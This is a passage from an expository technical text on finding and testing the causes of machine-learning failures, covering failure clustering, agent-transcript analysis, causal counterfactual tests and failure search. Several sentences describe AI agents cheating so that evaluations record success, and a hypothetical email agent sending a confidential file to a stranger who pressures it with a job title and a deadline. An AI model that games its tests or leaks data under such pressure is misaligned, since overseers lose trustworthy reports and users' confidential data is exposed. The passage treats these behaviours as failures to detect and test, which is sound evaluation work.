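Chen and colleagues also tested whether the slices in a list are separate problems. They trained ResNet18 further on 20 pictures from one slice, white teddy bears that are sitting. Then they measured its accuracy on that slice, on slices that shared one of its tags (other white bears or other sitting bears), and on slices that shared neither.

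| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The repaired slice | 0.500 | 0.875 |
| Slices sharing a tag with it | 0.840 | 0.862 |
| Slices sharing no tag | 0.829 | 0.791 |

The repair also helped slightly with the overlapping slices, which suggests that several entries can come from the same weakness. This was a single small experiment, and the repaired slice may have contained as few as 16 images, so the exact figures are not reliable. But Chen and colleagues' conclusion that slices are not distinct bugs fits how the search works, since "white", "sitting" and "white, sitting" can all qualify because of the same pictures. A catalogue of a thousand slices may therefore describe only a few dozen problems. The fall in the last row, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the 20 new pictures, is a reason to retest the whole catalogue after each repair, including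 entries that seem unrelated to it.

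## Grouping the failures themselves

Slice discovery needs a model's successes as well as its errors, and engineers don't always have both. A manufacturer may keep recordings only of near-crashes, and a company with a language-model agent may hear mainly about conversations that ended in complaints. Failure clustering needs only the failures. A program groups similar failures, and a person then tries to identify what the members of each group, or failure cluster, have in common. This makes thousands of errors manageable, but the shared feature may be just as common among the successes.

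### HUDD, step by step

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues developed HUDD (heatmap-based unsupervised debugging of deep neural networks, or DNNs) with IEE, a supplier of sensors for car interiors, and describe it in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020). Most of the networks they studied monitor the driver. One sorts the direction of the driver's gaze into eight classes, and if it errs, the car may not detect that the driver has stopped watching the road.

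Two photographs can look quite different and still fail for the same reason. HUDD therefore compares what happened inside the network, which consists of layers of small calculating units called neurons. For each misclassified image, it takes the network's score for the answer it gave and shares this score out backwards, layer by layer, among the neurons that produced it. If neuron *l* has relevance *R*ₗ, then neuron *i* in the layer below receives

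*R*ᵢ = Σₗ (*z*ᵢₗ / Σₖ *z*ₖₗ) × *R*ₗ,

where *z*ᵢₗ measures how much *i* contributed to *l*. If a neuron with relevance 8 got three quarters of its input from one neuron and a quarter from another, they receive 6 and 2. The result for each layer is a heatmap, a table of how much each neuron mattered to the wrong answer.

HUDD rescales the heatmaps to run from 0 to 1 and calculates the distance between every pair of images,

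*d*(*a*, *b*) = √Σ (*H*ₐ − *H*ᵦ)²,

where the sum runs over all the neurons in the layer. Each image then starts as a cluster of its own, and the program repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters. It stops at roughly the point where having more clusters would no longer make them much tighter. It does this for every layer and keeps the clusters from the layer where they are tightest.

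In the last step, an engineer looks at a few images from each cluster, or at an animation of all of them, and names what they share. The pupil was barely visible in two of the gaze clusters, and the gaze was close to the boundary between two classes in two others. A fifth contained eyes looking straight ahead, for which the network had no class. These problems need different remedies, since more training images may help near a boundary but cannot add a missing class. One of the clusters with barely visible pupils came from unlikely face positions that the image simulator had produced, so it was partly a defect of the test data.

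The gaze network had made 5,371 errors, which HUDD sorted into 16 clusters. An engineer who looks at five images from each sees 80 pictures, or 1.5% of the total. To find out whether the clusters meant anything, Fahmy and colleagues used the simulator's settings, such as the angle of the head. For each cluster and setting they calculated

reduction = 1 − (variance within the cluster / variance among all failures).

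A cluster counted as explanatory if a setting already suspected of causing errors had a reduction of at least 50% and an average close to a suspect value. By this measure, 13 of 15 gaze clusters were explanatory, as were 15 of 17 for a network that detects head position and 8 of 14 for one that detects closed eyes. The two unexplained head-position clusters contained faces with visible white teeth, which were absent from the training images and were not among the suspected causes.

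The test is rather lenient because it counts an average gaze angle within 11.25 degrees of a class boundary as close. The boundaries are 45 degrees apart, so half of all possible angles qualify, and a cluster with a narrow range of gaze angles has an even chance of passing by luck. The variance formula also compares each cluster only with other failures, so a cluster with a high score is distinctive among errors, but its shared feature may still be common among correct answers.

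### SAFE and the test with planted causes

HUDD needs access to a network's internals, which a carmaker may not have if it buys the network from a supplier. SAFE, which Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) presented in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, needs only the misclassified images. A second network, trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, turns each image into 512 numbers, which a standard statistical method compresses to 256. An algorithm called DBSCAN then finds where many images lie close together, joins neighbouring images into clusters of any shape, and leaves out isolated images as noise.

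The table compares the two methods. The last two columns show how many of the suspect values at least one cluster captured. SAFE's figures are medians over ten trained versions of each network.

| Network | Clusters, HUDD | Clusters, SAFE | Explanatory, HUDD | Explanatory, SAFE | Suspect values found, HUDD | Suspect values found, SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 16 | 25 | 87% | 86% | 71% | 92% |
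| Closed eyes | 14 | 26 | 57% | 100% | 50% | 64% |
| Head position | 17 | 24 | 88% | 90% | 60% | 80% |

According to the 2020 paper, HUDD identified all the distinct root causes of error. On this later measure, HUDD missed between 29% and 50% of the suspect values. SAFE found more of them, but it also produced more clusters for these networks, which gave it more chances to find them.

Attaoui and colleagues also tested the manual step by giving 19 doctoral students images from a cluster and asking what the images had in common. With five images, 89% answered correctly, compared with 84% for ten and 74% for fifteen, although the differences were not statistically significant. Five images per cluster therefore seem to be enough, at least for this task. But the students chose from a list of descriptions that included the right one, whereas an engineer with a new network has no such list and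 may have to spot a feature nobody anticipated, such as visible white teeth.

Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, designed a better test by planting the causes of failure. They took images that six networks handled correctly and altered them until the networks failed, for instance by drawing a mask or sunglasses on a driver, darkening the picture or adding blur. This gave 29 combinations of network and cause. They mixed the altered images with the networks' ordinary failures and tried 99 ways of clustering them. A planted cause counted as found if it accounted for at least 90% of the images in at least one cluster.

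The version they recommend is close to SAFE and found 28 of the 29. Methods based on heatmaps did worse, probably because darkness or blur affects the whole picture, while a heatmap mostly shows which parts influenced the answer. Two blurred faces with shadows in different places can end up in different clusters.

Rare causes were harder to find. The recommended version found every cause that made up at least 18% of the failures, but only 85% of the rarer ones, and no version did well with causes below 5%. This matters for safety because a rare condition may be one that nobody has prepared for. The recommended version also needed 174 clusters to capture the 28 causes, about six for each, so the number of clusters is a poor guide to the number of causes. Versions that produced only 18 to 24 clusters found 52% to 69% of the causes.

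### SEDE writes the condition down

An engineer may notice that the drivers in a cluster have all turned their heads but overlook that the light also comes from one side. SEDE, by Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, replaces the engineer's description with a rule. It starts from HUDD clusters of real photographs and uses a simulator to generate three sets of images for each cluster:

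1. varied images that belong to the cluster, judged by their heatmaps;
2. images close to these on which the network fails;
3. for each failing image, a very similar one that the network gets right.

A program then looks for rules that use ranges of the simulator's settings to separate the failing images from the correct ones. In one example, the network fails if the head is turned more than 50.34 degrees to one side, or if it is tilted more than 60 degrees and turned more than 30. SEDE also adds any range of a setting that the failing images share, even if the correct ones share it too, so parts of a rule may be unrelated to the failure.

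To check each rule, the researchers generated 500 new images that matched it and compared the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on 500 random simulated images.

| Network | Clusters that yielded a rule | Accuracy on random images | Accuracy on images matching a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head position, simple simulator | 7 of 10 | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% |
| Head position, detailed simulator | 10 of 11 | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% |
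| Facial landmarks | 9 of 10 | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% |

Accuracy was significantly lower for 25 of the 26 rules. This is much stronger evidence than a cluster alone, because the researchers counted successes as well as failures under each rule. Retraining with images generated from the rules raised the second network's accuracy on real photographs from 51.0% to 69.7%. Retraining with images chosen by HUDD raised it to 60.7%, and retraining with random images raised it to 55.6%.

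SEDE can describe only what the simulator can vary. It failed on one cluster, possibly because the people in it wore jewellery, which the simulator could not draw. The real test photographs for head position all showed the same person, so some clusters may reflect that person's face. The 500-image checks took place in the simulator, so the rules still need to be tested on real drivers.

### Sorting long transcripts

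An agent's failure is recorded in a transcript of everything the agent read, wrote and did. A transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, an overview of the tool Docent. No simulator can vary a transcript's settings one by one, and an embedding of the whole text would probably reflect the subject of the task more than the mistake. Usually, a language model reads each transcript and writes a short description for the program to group.

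*Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for studying how people use its Claude models. A model extracts several facets from each conversation, such as its topic or the task the user requested. Another model turns one facet into an embedding, and the k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each conversation to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats both steps. A language model then summarises each group, and the system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can go from "writing assistance" down to help with a dark comedy.

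The groups depend largely on the choice of facet. If the facet is the requested task, failed conversations about refunds will form one group whether the agent misread the policy or gave in to pressure. To group them by the kind of mistake, the model has to describe each mistake, and it may do so wrongly. HUDD forms clusters before anyone tries to explain them, but this method clusters the model's descriptions, so similar descriptions will form a neat cluster even if they are all wrong.

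Privacy rules can remove rare failures from the results. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from Clio's results, describes how Clio discards clusters with few conversations or users, and gives 50 conversations as an example threshold. At that threshold, a dangerous failure that occurred in 40 conversations would disappear from the results unless it was grouped into a larger cluster.

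*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for examining agents, released by the research organisation Transluce. Transluce's *Docent Agent* page recommends having a model judge name the main failures in each transcript. The tool then groups these failures into categories and subdivides the categories until each is specific enough for a developer to act on. In the sample instructions, the user also asks for failures that are common in the dataset. Looking for common failures makes sense for improving a product, but someone compiling a catalogue of hazards would have to ask for severe failures as well.

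Another Docent procedure also uses successful runs. Transluce used it to find out why one coding model, GPT-5.1 Codex, did worse than its predecessor on a benchmark called Terminal-Bench. For tasks on which the newer model did worse, Docent compared that model's failed runs with the older model's successful ones and checked whether avoiding a mistake had made a difference to the successful runs. If the older model made the same mistake and still completed the task, the mistake probably doesn't explain the failure. Because the comparison explains a difference between two models, it would miss a condition that makes both fail.

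With agents, even the division into failures and successes can be wrong. Meng and colleagues say Docent can find faulty tasks and problems in the software around the model. A cluster of failures with these causes reveals little about the model. The opposite error occurs when an agent cheats and the test records a success, and clustering only the recorded failures will miss these cases. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes how the center built AI tools to find them in its own tests.

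The planted-cause test would also work on transcripts. Testers could break a tool in some runs and put a misleading instruction in others, then check whether the program separates the two kinds of failure. They could also repeat the process with a different summarising model. If most transcripts then changed groups, the groups would depend more on the summaries than on the failures.

### Incidents from real use

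Public incident databases record events that involved harm or a near miss, unlike test sets, whose failures may never hurt anyone. The databases can also contain situations that no tester thought of. A program can group incident reports in the same way as transcripts, but the reports seldom include the logs needed to identify a trigger.

Incident reports are also a selective sample. A fleet of robot taxis might have 50 failures by day and 50 at night. If 60% of the night failures reach the database, perhaps because they are more dramatic, but only 40% of the day failures do, the database will contain 30 night cases and 20 day cases. Night then accounts for 60% of the reports but only half of the failures. An incident database can therefore show that a type of failure happens and suggest a condition to test, but it cannot supply a failure rate.

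### The missing denominator

Even a complete record of failures has this last limitation. Suppose that 60 of a detector's 100 failures happened at night. Whether night is a problem depends on how many of all the inputs came at night. For any condition *c*, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(fail | *c*) = *P*(*c* | fail) × *P*(fail) / *P*(*c*),

and dividing both sides by *P*(fail) gives

*P*(fail | *c*) / *P*(fail) = *P*(*c* | fail) / *P*(*c*).

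The left side is the failure rate under the condition divided by the overall failure rate. The right side is the condition's share of failures divided by its share of inputs. Night accounts for 60% of the failures, so its ratio exceeds 1 only if fewer than 60% of the inputs came at night. The table assumes 10,000 inputs.

| Inputs at night | Failure rate at night | Failure rate by day | Night rate / average rate |
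|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.0% | 0.6% | 2.0 |
| 6,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 8,000 | 0.75% | 2.0% | 0.75 |

The cluster of 60 night failures is the same in all three rows, so studying the cluster alone cannot show which row is true. In the last row, night is the safer time. A narrower condition, such as an unlit road at night, could still be a trigger in any of the rows, but checking that would require a separate count. A ratio above 1 shows only a correlation. Proving that the condition causes the failures takes a different kind of test, which the next section describes.

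SEDE avoids the problem by generating as many matching inputs as it needs. The network failed on 93.8% of images that matched SEDE's most effective rule, compared with 13.0% of random images. To judge the danger on the road, engineers would also need to know how often drivers turn their heads that far, which they could measure because the rule is stated in degrees.

### From a cluster to an entry

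Without a simulator, the denominator has to come from successful runs. Suppose an agent has failed in 400 of 10,000 runs, and in one cluster of 80 failures it tried to open a file that didn't exist. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* page uses almost the same behaviour as an example of something to search for. But a triggering condition has to describe the situation the agent was in, not what it did. A better candidate is "the instructions name a file that is missing", which a tester can check before the run starts.

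The tester then turns this phrase into precise criteria. Docent has a function for this, which Transluce describes as a way to measure how common a behaviour is. The person or model that applies the criteria should not know how each run ended, or they may look harder for the missing file in the failures.

Suppose the criteria fit 100 of the 400 failures, including 20 that the program had put in other clusters. The tester also draws 300 of the 9,600 successes at random and finds that 15 of them, or 5%, fit. That suggests about 480 matching successes overall, so the failure rate when a file is missing is

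100 / (100 + 480) = 17%,

compared with 4% on average. A sample of 300 leaves some uncertainty, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 25%, but all of that range is well above the average. If 90 of the 300 successes had fitted instead, the estimate would have been 100 / (100 + 2,880), or 3.4%, and the tester would have had no reason to add the entry.

If a company has kept its failures and a random sample of successes but doesn't know the total number of runs, it can't calculate a failure rate. It can still compare odds, as epidemiologists do when they compare patients with healthy people. The odds of a missing file are 100 to 300 among the failures and 15 to 285 among the sampled successes, a ratio of about 6.3. A ratio near 1 would have meant that the cluster reflected the agent's ordinary work.

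Because the tester got the idea from these same failures, the figures may be too high, and a count on new runs would be more reliable. The catalogue entry should then give the condition, the criteria for recognising it, the failure rate with its range, the average rate for comparison, and the version of the agent tested.

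## Changing one feature of an input to test for a cause

Low sun triggers missed detections if a detector would have found some of the pedestrians it missed had the sun been higher. A recording cannot show this because it captures each scene with the sun in only one position. Engineers can test the claim with a counterfactual input, a copy of the scene in which they change one feature and keep the rest. If the detector finds a pedestrian in one version and misses the same pedestrian in the other, the changed feature caused the different result.

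Suppose engineers use a simulator to render 500 street scenes, each with one pedestrian, first without low sun and then with it.

| | Found with low sun | Missed with low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Found without low sun | 390 | 60 |
| Missed without low sun | 10 | 40 |

In low sun, the detector misses 60 pedestrians it otherwise detects and detects 10 it otherwise misses, perhaps because a few people stand out better as silhouettes. Low sun therefore lowers the detection rate by (60 − 10) / 500, or 10 percentage points. If it made no difference, the two kinds of change would be about equally common, and a split as uneven as 60 to 10 would happen by chance less than once in a billion times. The true effect is probably between 7 and 13 points. The engineers would need nearly 1,000 unrelated scenes with low sun and as many without to estimate it as precisely.

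A catalogue entry should give the number of both losses and gains, since a condition that caused 60 of each would have no net effect but would still trigger 60 misses. The 60 scenes are also worth examining for what else the full triggering condition includes, such as a pale coat or a wet road, because low sun alone did not hide the pedestrian in the other 390.

Each pair is reliable only if the simulator and the detector give the same result when nothing changes. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) cites a bug report about CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, whose pedestrians did not behave identically on every run. A simple precaution is to run some scenes twice unchanged and count how many detections flip.

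### Setting a condition and observing it

Engineers cannot change the sun's position in recordings of real traffic, so they can only compare pictures with a low sun to pictures without one, and the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, the sun is often low during rush hour, when streets are crowded and pedestrians block one another from view. The next table gives invented figures for 2,000 recorded pictures.

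| Street | Pictures with low sun | Missed | Pictures without low sun | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 800 | 200 (25%) | 200 | 30 (15%) |
| Quiet | 200 | 30 (15%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 230 (23%) | 1,000 | 70 (7%) |

The observed error rates differ by 16 points, but low sun adds only 10 points on either kind of street. The crowds account for the other 6.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation that keeps the two figures apart, and Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, apply it to road safety. The expression *P*(miss | low sun) is the error rate in pictures that happen to have a low sun. The expression *P*(miss | do(low sun)) is the error rate that would result if someone lowered the sun in every picture and left everything else to run its course. The "do" stands for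 an intervention, which overrides whatever normally determines the height of the sun. The average causal effect of a condition *X* on an outcome *Y* is then

E(*Y* | do(*X* = present)) − E(*Y* | do(*X* = absent)),

where E is the average. The simulated pairs measure this directly. From recordings, engineers can calculate it if they know which other features to hold constant. If *S* stands for those features, then

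*P*(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ *P*(*Y* | *X*, *S* = *s*) × *P*(*S* = *s*),

where the sum runs over the possible values *s*. Half of all the pictures show crowded streets, so the error rate with low sun is 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 15% = 20%. Without low sun it is 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 5% = 10%, and the difference is the 10 points that belong to the sun.

To choose *S*, engineers draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each feature to whatever it may directly influence. Here, the time of day affects both the sun's height and the crowds, and the crowds affect the detector. Holding the crowds constant blocks this indirect connection between sun and misses. But *S* must not include anything that the condition influences. For instance, low sun may cause misses by reducing image contrast, so comparing only pictures of equal contrast would remove part of the effect the engineers want to measure.

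The result depends on the graph being correct, and data may not reveal an error in it. Koopmann and colleagues built two small models that gave heavy rain different causes, and both produced heavy rain equally often. In their main example, engineers estimating how a slippery road affects the danger of a situation would have to record nine other quantities, from tyre pressure to planned steering. If commuters also tend to wear dark coats and nobody has recorded clothing, the calculation for low sun will be wrong too.

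The test result also depends on how the condition is defined. Koopmann and colleagues note that the German weather service counts more than 10 mm of rain in an hour as heavy, while an American definition starts at 7.6 mm. If engineers set the threshold much too low, they will group drizzle with downpours, and the effect of heavy rain may not show up in the results.

An experiment needs fewer of these assumptions, but experiments in real traffic can hurt people. Koopmann and colleagues argue that such experiments are defensible only if researchers expect them to reduce the danger or leave it unchanged, which rules out putting black ice on a public road to test its effect. Riskier experiments have to be run on test tracks or in simulators, and their results apply to real traffic only if causes work the same way there.

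### A cyclist at a junction

Neurohr, of the German Aerospace Center, used the driving simulator CARLA to estimate the causal effects of three potential triggering conditions: poor local lighting, parked cars that block the view, and heavy rain. In the simulation, a car drives straight through a three-way junction, and a cyclist turns left across its path without giving way. YOLOv4, a trained detector, finds objects in images from the car's front camera.

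Neurohr drew a causal graph for each condition. The condition is one value of a variable in the graph, such as "low" for lighting. The arrows end at a measure of danger, the deceleration the car needs to avoid a collision. The data came from 900 runs with random values for the car's target speed (25 to 60 km/h), the cyclist's target speed (10 to 25 km/h), the number of parked cars (up to seven) and the weather.

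| Comparison | Average causal effect on required braking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Low instead of high lighting | 0.85 m/s² | 1.28 |
| View blocked instead of clear | 2.01 m/s² | 1.82 |
| High instead of low precipitation | −0.03 m/s² | 0.99 |

The figures imply that poor lighting raised the required braking from about 3.0 to 3.9 m/s², and parked cars from about 2.5 to 4.5 m/s². They come without margins of error. Rain had almost no effect because, as Neurohr points out, CARLA did not implement it. He concluded that the driving system fails in the simulation and "the simulation fails regarding precipitation". An engineer unaware of this might have removed heavy rain from the catalogue.

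The study improves on a count of missed detections by measuring danger to the cyclist. But the largest effect may have little to do with the detector, since parked cars would hide a cyclist from any camera and from a human driver. Engineers could test this by repeating the 900 runs with a simulated car that detects everything in its line of sight. If blocked views made that car brake just as hard, the danger would come from the junction and the car's approach speed, and a better detector would not help.

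### Rendering the scene again

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for running such experiments on image classifiers and detectors. The user supplies three-dimensional models of objects and surroundings and chooses what to vary, such as the angle, the distance, the background or the object's surface. The program renders the combinations, runs the vision model on them and records where it fails. The researchers used the tool to test ResNet-18, a small network trained on ImageNet's large collection of labelled photographs.

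One of their experiments tested why the network recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside of the mug was visible. Mugs in the training photographs usually contain coffee, so the researchers suspected that the network relied on the drink. They kept the mug and camera in place and filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network gave the same answer for all the mixtures from only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, while more water shifted its answers towards "bucket" and more milk towards "cup" or "pill bottle". One researcher got from the initial suspicion to this result in less than a day.

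In another experiment, the network recognised mugs across 408 backgrounds better against skies, fields and mountains than in buildings and cities. If it had relied on context, it should have done best indoors, where people use mugs. Accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose, so clutter was a better explanation than an unfamiliar place. A slice labelled "indoor" would have shown a real drop in accuracy, but an engineer who responded by collecting more pictures of mugs in kitchens might have misjudged the problem.

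The program can also change two features at once. The network usually recognised an orange at double magnification, but it failed when the enlarged orange was in front of one well-lit mountain scene. The magnification and the background form a combined condition, like fog and darkness in the earlier example.

A common objection is that a network may be reacting to the simulator's graphics. There is some support for this, because ResNet-18 recognised the rendered mug only 13.4% of the time, even in an easy pose on a plain white background, compared with 42.0% for real photographs of mugs. Leclerc and colleagues therefore tested the objection using a real room and a three-dimensional model of it. For each of several objects, they chose five rendered scenes that the network classified correctly and five that it got wrong. They then used a phone app to position the real object to match each scene,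 and photographed the result.

In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Half of the chosen scenes were failures, so about 50% would have matched even if the renderings had nothing to do with reality. The result is good evidence that most of the simulated failures were real, at least for household objects in one carefully modelled room. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are difficult to reproduce. A wet street at night is full of reflections, so the 85% figure may not apply there. Engineers can repeat the check by recreating a sample of their own simulated scenes on a test track.

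### Editing a photograph

Three-dimensional scenes take work to build and can include only objects that someone has modelled. Image generators are quicker and can vary almost anything that people can describe. Wiles and colleagues (2022) published a method that generates explanations for clusters of errors. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) instead edits existing photographs, so each new picture can be compared with its original.

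LANCE first uses a model to caption a photograph. A language model then changes one part of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture (a photograph might become a sculpture). Finally, an image generator edits the photograph to match the new caption, with the aim of leaving the rest unchanged. In one example, the huskies pulling a sled became schnauzers, and the network being tested no longer recognised a dog sled. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that the network's training pictures contained few sleds pulled by schnauzers.

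They tested four classifiers on 50 photographs from each of 15 ImageNet classes. As a control, they had the generator rebuild each photograph without any edit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNext | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 56.3 |
| Rebuilt without an edit | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Edited by changing a random word | 78.8 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 50.1 |
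| Edited by LANCE | 74.0 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 48.3 |

Rebuilding the pictures made almost no difference, so the generator's general style doesn't explain the lower scores. But this control doesn't test whether an edit changed more than it should have. When the caption changed from "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator also altered the person's apparent gender and added muscles. Another edit turned a typewriter into a stapler, which has no space bar, even though "space bar" was supposed to be the correct answer.

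Prabhu and colleagues asked 15 people to rate 50 of the edited pictures. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 4.5 for changing only what the edit required and 3.7 for carrying out the edit correctly. The original label was still plausible for 95% of the pictures. The remaining 5% could explain a large part of the result, although Prabhu and colleagues consider such problems too rare to matter much. If a classifier used to recognise 80% of those pictures and is now marked wrong on all of them because the object is gone, its accuracy falls by 4 points, and ResNet-50 lost only 5.8. For ConvNext, the same calculation gives 4.3 points, as much as its entire loss. The share of spoiled labels is also uncertain because only 50 pictures were rated. The average drop is therefore weak evidence that these classifiers depend on irrelevant features.

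Engineers can avoid this problem by having people check every edited picture and counting only the pairs in which the label still holds. They also have to decide which extra changes are acceptable. On a real street, a lower sun lengthens shadows and reddens the light, so these changes are part of the condition being tested. The muscles an image generator gives a lifeguard come from its stereotypes and are not part of the condition. This distinction is easier to make with a simulator, where engineers can see which setting they changed, than with an image generator, where they have to look at each result.

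### Editing a prompt

The same test works on language models, and text is easier to edit than a photograph. Suppose an agent that handles a company's email sends a confidential file to a stranger whose message contained a job title ("I'm the new finance director") and a deadline ("the auditors need it in ten minutes"). The agent may respond differently each time, so a tester runs it 20 times on the original message, 20 times without the deadline and 20 times without the job title. If it sends the file in 12 runs with the original message, 3 without the deadline and 11 without the job title, the deadline was probably part of the trigger. The job title may or may not have contributed, because with so few runs the difference between 12 and 11 could easily be chance.

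The tester should also delete a harmless sentence of similar length, in case the agent is sensitive to any change in wording. Deleting the deadline showed that this particular message needed one to succeed. To measure how often a deadline is enough to change the outcome, the tester can add it to requests that the agent has refused.

The tester can find a minimal trigger by deleting one sentence at a time and keeping each deletion that leaves the failure rate high. The tester stops when deleting any remaining sentence would lower the rate, which leaves a short message that still causes the failure. Programmers have long used this procedure, called delta debugging, to shrink the inputs that crash their software. It finds one minimal message, but there may be others. In long conversations, deleting a message can make later replies incoherent.

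When testing agents, it is often better to change the environment than the instructions. The previous section ended with a candidate entry, "the instructions name a file that is missing", which the tester had supported only by comparing different runs. Tasks that name missing files may be harder in other ways, for instance because someone wrote them carelessly. The tester could take tasks in which the file exists, delete it, and rerun the agent on the same instructions. If the failure rate rises, careless writing cannot explain the increase.

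### Searching for failing inputs

In the examples so far, someone had to suspect a condition before testing it. A program can also generate conditions systematically and keep those that cause failures. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for image generators, which turn a written prompt into a picture. The team compiled 758 things to draw, such as "dog" or "table", and 437 attributes, such as "wooden" or "jumping". With up to two attributes for each thing, there were about 7.36 million sensible combinations.

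The search starts with objects alone, such as "dog", and adds one attribute at a time. For each combination, the generator draws 25 pictures, and a second model answers multiple-choice questions about what they show. The combination fails if fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt. If "dog" fails, the program skips "jumping dog", on the assumption that extra attributes only make the task harder. Unless an object failed by itself, every failure on the list therefore has a simpler version that the generator could draw, so the last attribute added is a plausible cause. Chen and colleagues mention rare exceptions to the assumption, such as a strawberry that is easier to draw when the prompt includes the word "red".

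Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, failed on 247,430 of the 439,467 combinations that the program tried.

| Attributes | Combinations tried | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 758 | 162 | 21% |
| One | 134,816 | 113,418 | 84% |
| Two | 303,893 | 133,850 | 44% |
| All | 439,467 | 247,430 | 56% |

The 56% failure rate excludes millions of combinations that the program skipped because a simpler version had already failed. If all of those would have failed too, as the search assumes, the generator can draw only 192,037 of the 7.36 million combinations, and the failure rate is about 97%. Neither percentage measures how often users see failures, because "dusty chopstick" counts as much as a prompt that people type every day. The number of failures is also a poor way to compare models. The newer SDXL Turbo had 439,942 failures, partly because it passed more of the simple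 tests and so faced more of the hard ones.

The judging model adds some uncertainty. It agreed with people on 96% of the things and about 85% of the attributes. With a pass mark of 80%, it could record good pictures as failures if it often misreads an attribute. But some failures are specific enough to be useful. When only the colour of a camera changed, Flux.1, a more recent generator, often failed to draw a grey one but managed other colours.

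The search required about 11 million pictures for Stable Diffusion 1.5. To reduce that number, a small trained network predicted which combinations would fail so that the program could try those first. At the two-attribute stage, this let the program find 10,000 failures in about 12,500 attempts.

Similar searches can look for hazardous behaviour such as collisions. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) used AI agents to design obstacle courses for a simulated robot, running the whole system on a laptop. The robot has to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting anything. One language model writes a layout as structured text, a second criticises it, and the first revises it. The simulator then runs the robot through the layout 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs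 or fewer, has more than 24 collisions or reaches less than three quarters of the tiles on average, the agents write similar layouts. Otherwise they try something new.

The researchers compared 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot completed about 80% of its runs in the random layouts. In the agents' layouts it succeeded less often and had more collisions. But the agents usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit. The random layouts had 1 to 20 tiles and often fewer obstacles, so the agents may have made the course harder simply by filling the room. Random layouts with 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer comparison.

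Hodge and colleagues also used the layouts to identify triggering conditions. The descriptions of two of the three lowest-scoring layouts mentioned a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point, so the researchers recorded this as a triggering condition. One of these two layouts was a revision of the other and, according to its description, had fewer obstacles near the start.

| Layout | Collisions in 50 runs | Runs that timed out | Average reward |
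|---|---|---|---|
| Original cluster | 144 | 2 | −42.9 |
| Revised, with fewer obstacles near the start | 89 | 15 | −105.8 |

Thinning out the cluster seems to have reduced collisions but left the robot stuck more often. This is almost a counterfactual test, but the language model may have moved other obstacles too, so the cause of each change is unclear. A proper test would be easy because each layout is a list of coordinates. An engineer could move the cluster to the far side of the room, leave the tiles and the other obstacles where they are, and run the robot again.

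### Possible failures and likely ones

A search can return a failure that will never happen in practice. With enough attempts, a program may find that a car hits a pedestrian who changes direction three times in two seconds while the camera flickers. Engineers who fix every such case will have less time for ordinary failures.

Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015 for systems that prevent aircraft collisions, takes likelihood into account during the search. The tester assigns a probability to every disturbance, such as a pedestrian's sudden step or an error in a sensor reading. A learning program then controls the disturbances in the simulator. It receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure, and a smaller penalty for every improbable disturbance it uses. In effect, it looks for the sequence of disturbances *x*₁, *x*₂,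 … that ends in a failure and has the highest value of

Σ log *P*(*xₜ*).

In an invented example, a crash that requires three pedestrian movements, each with a probability of 1 in 100, has a likelihood of one in a million. A crash that requires four noisy sensor readings, each with a probability of 1 in 10, has a likelihood of one in 10,000, so the program ranks it higher. The ranking depends on the probabilities that the tester assigned. The most likely failure is only one of many, so its likelihood is not the system's failure rate. Hodge and colleagues object that searching by this kind of trial-and-error learning needs millions of training rounds and a complicated system of rewards, and lacks a language model's general knowledge. Their own agents use that knowledge to propose layouts but do not estimate how likely each layout is.

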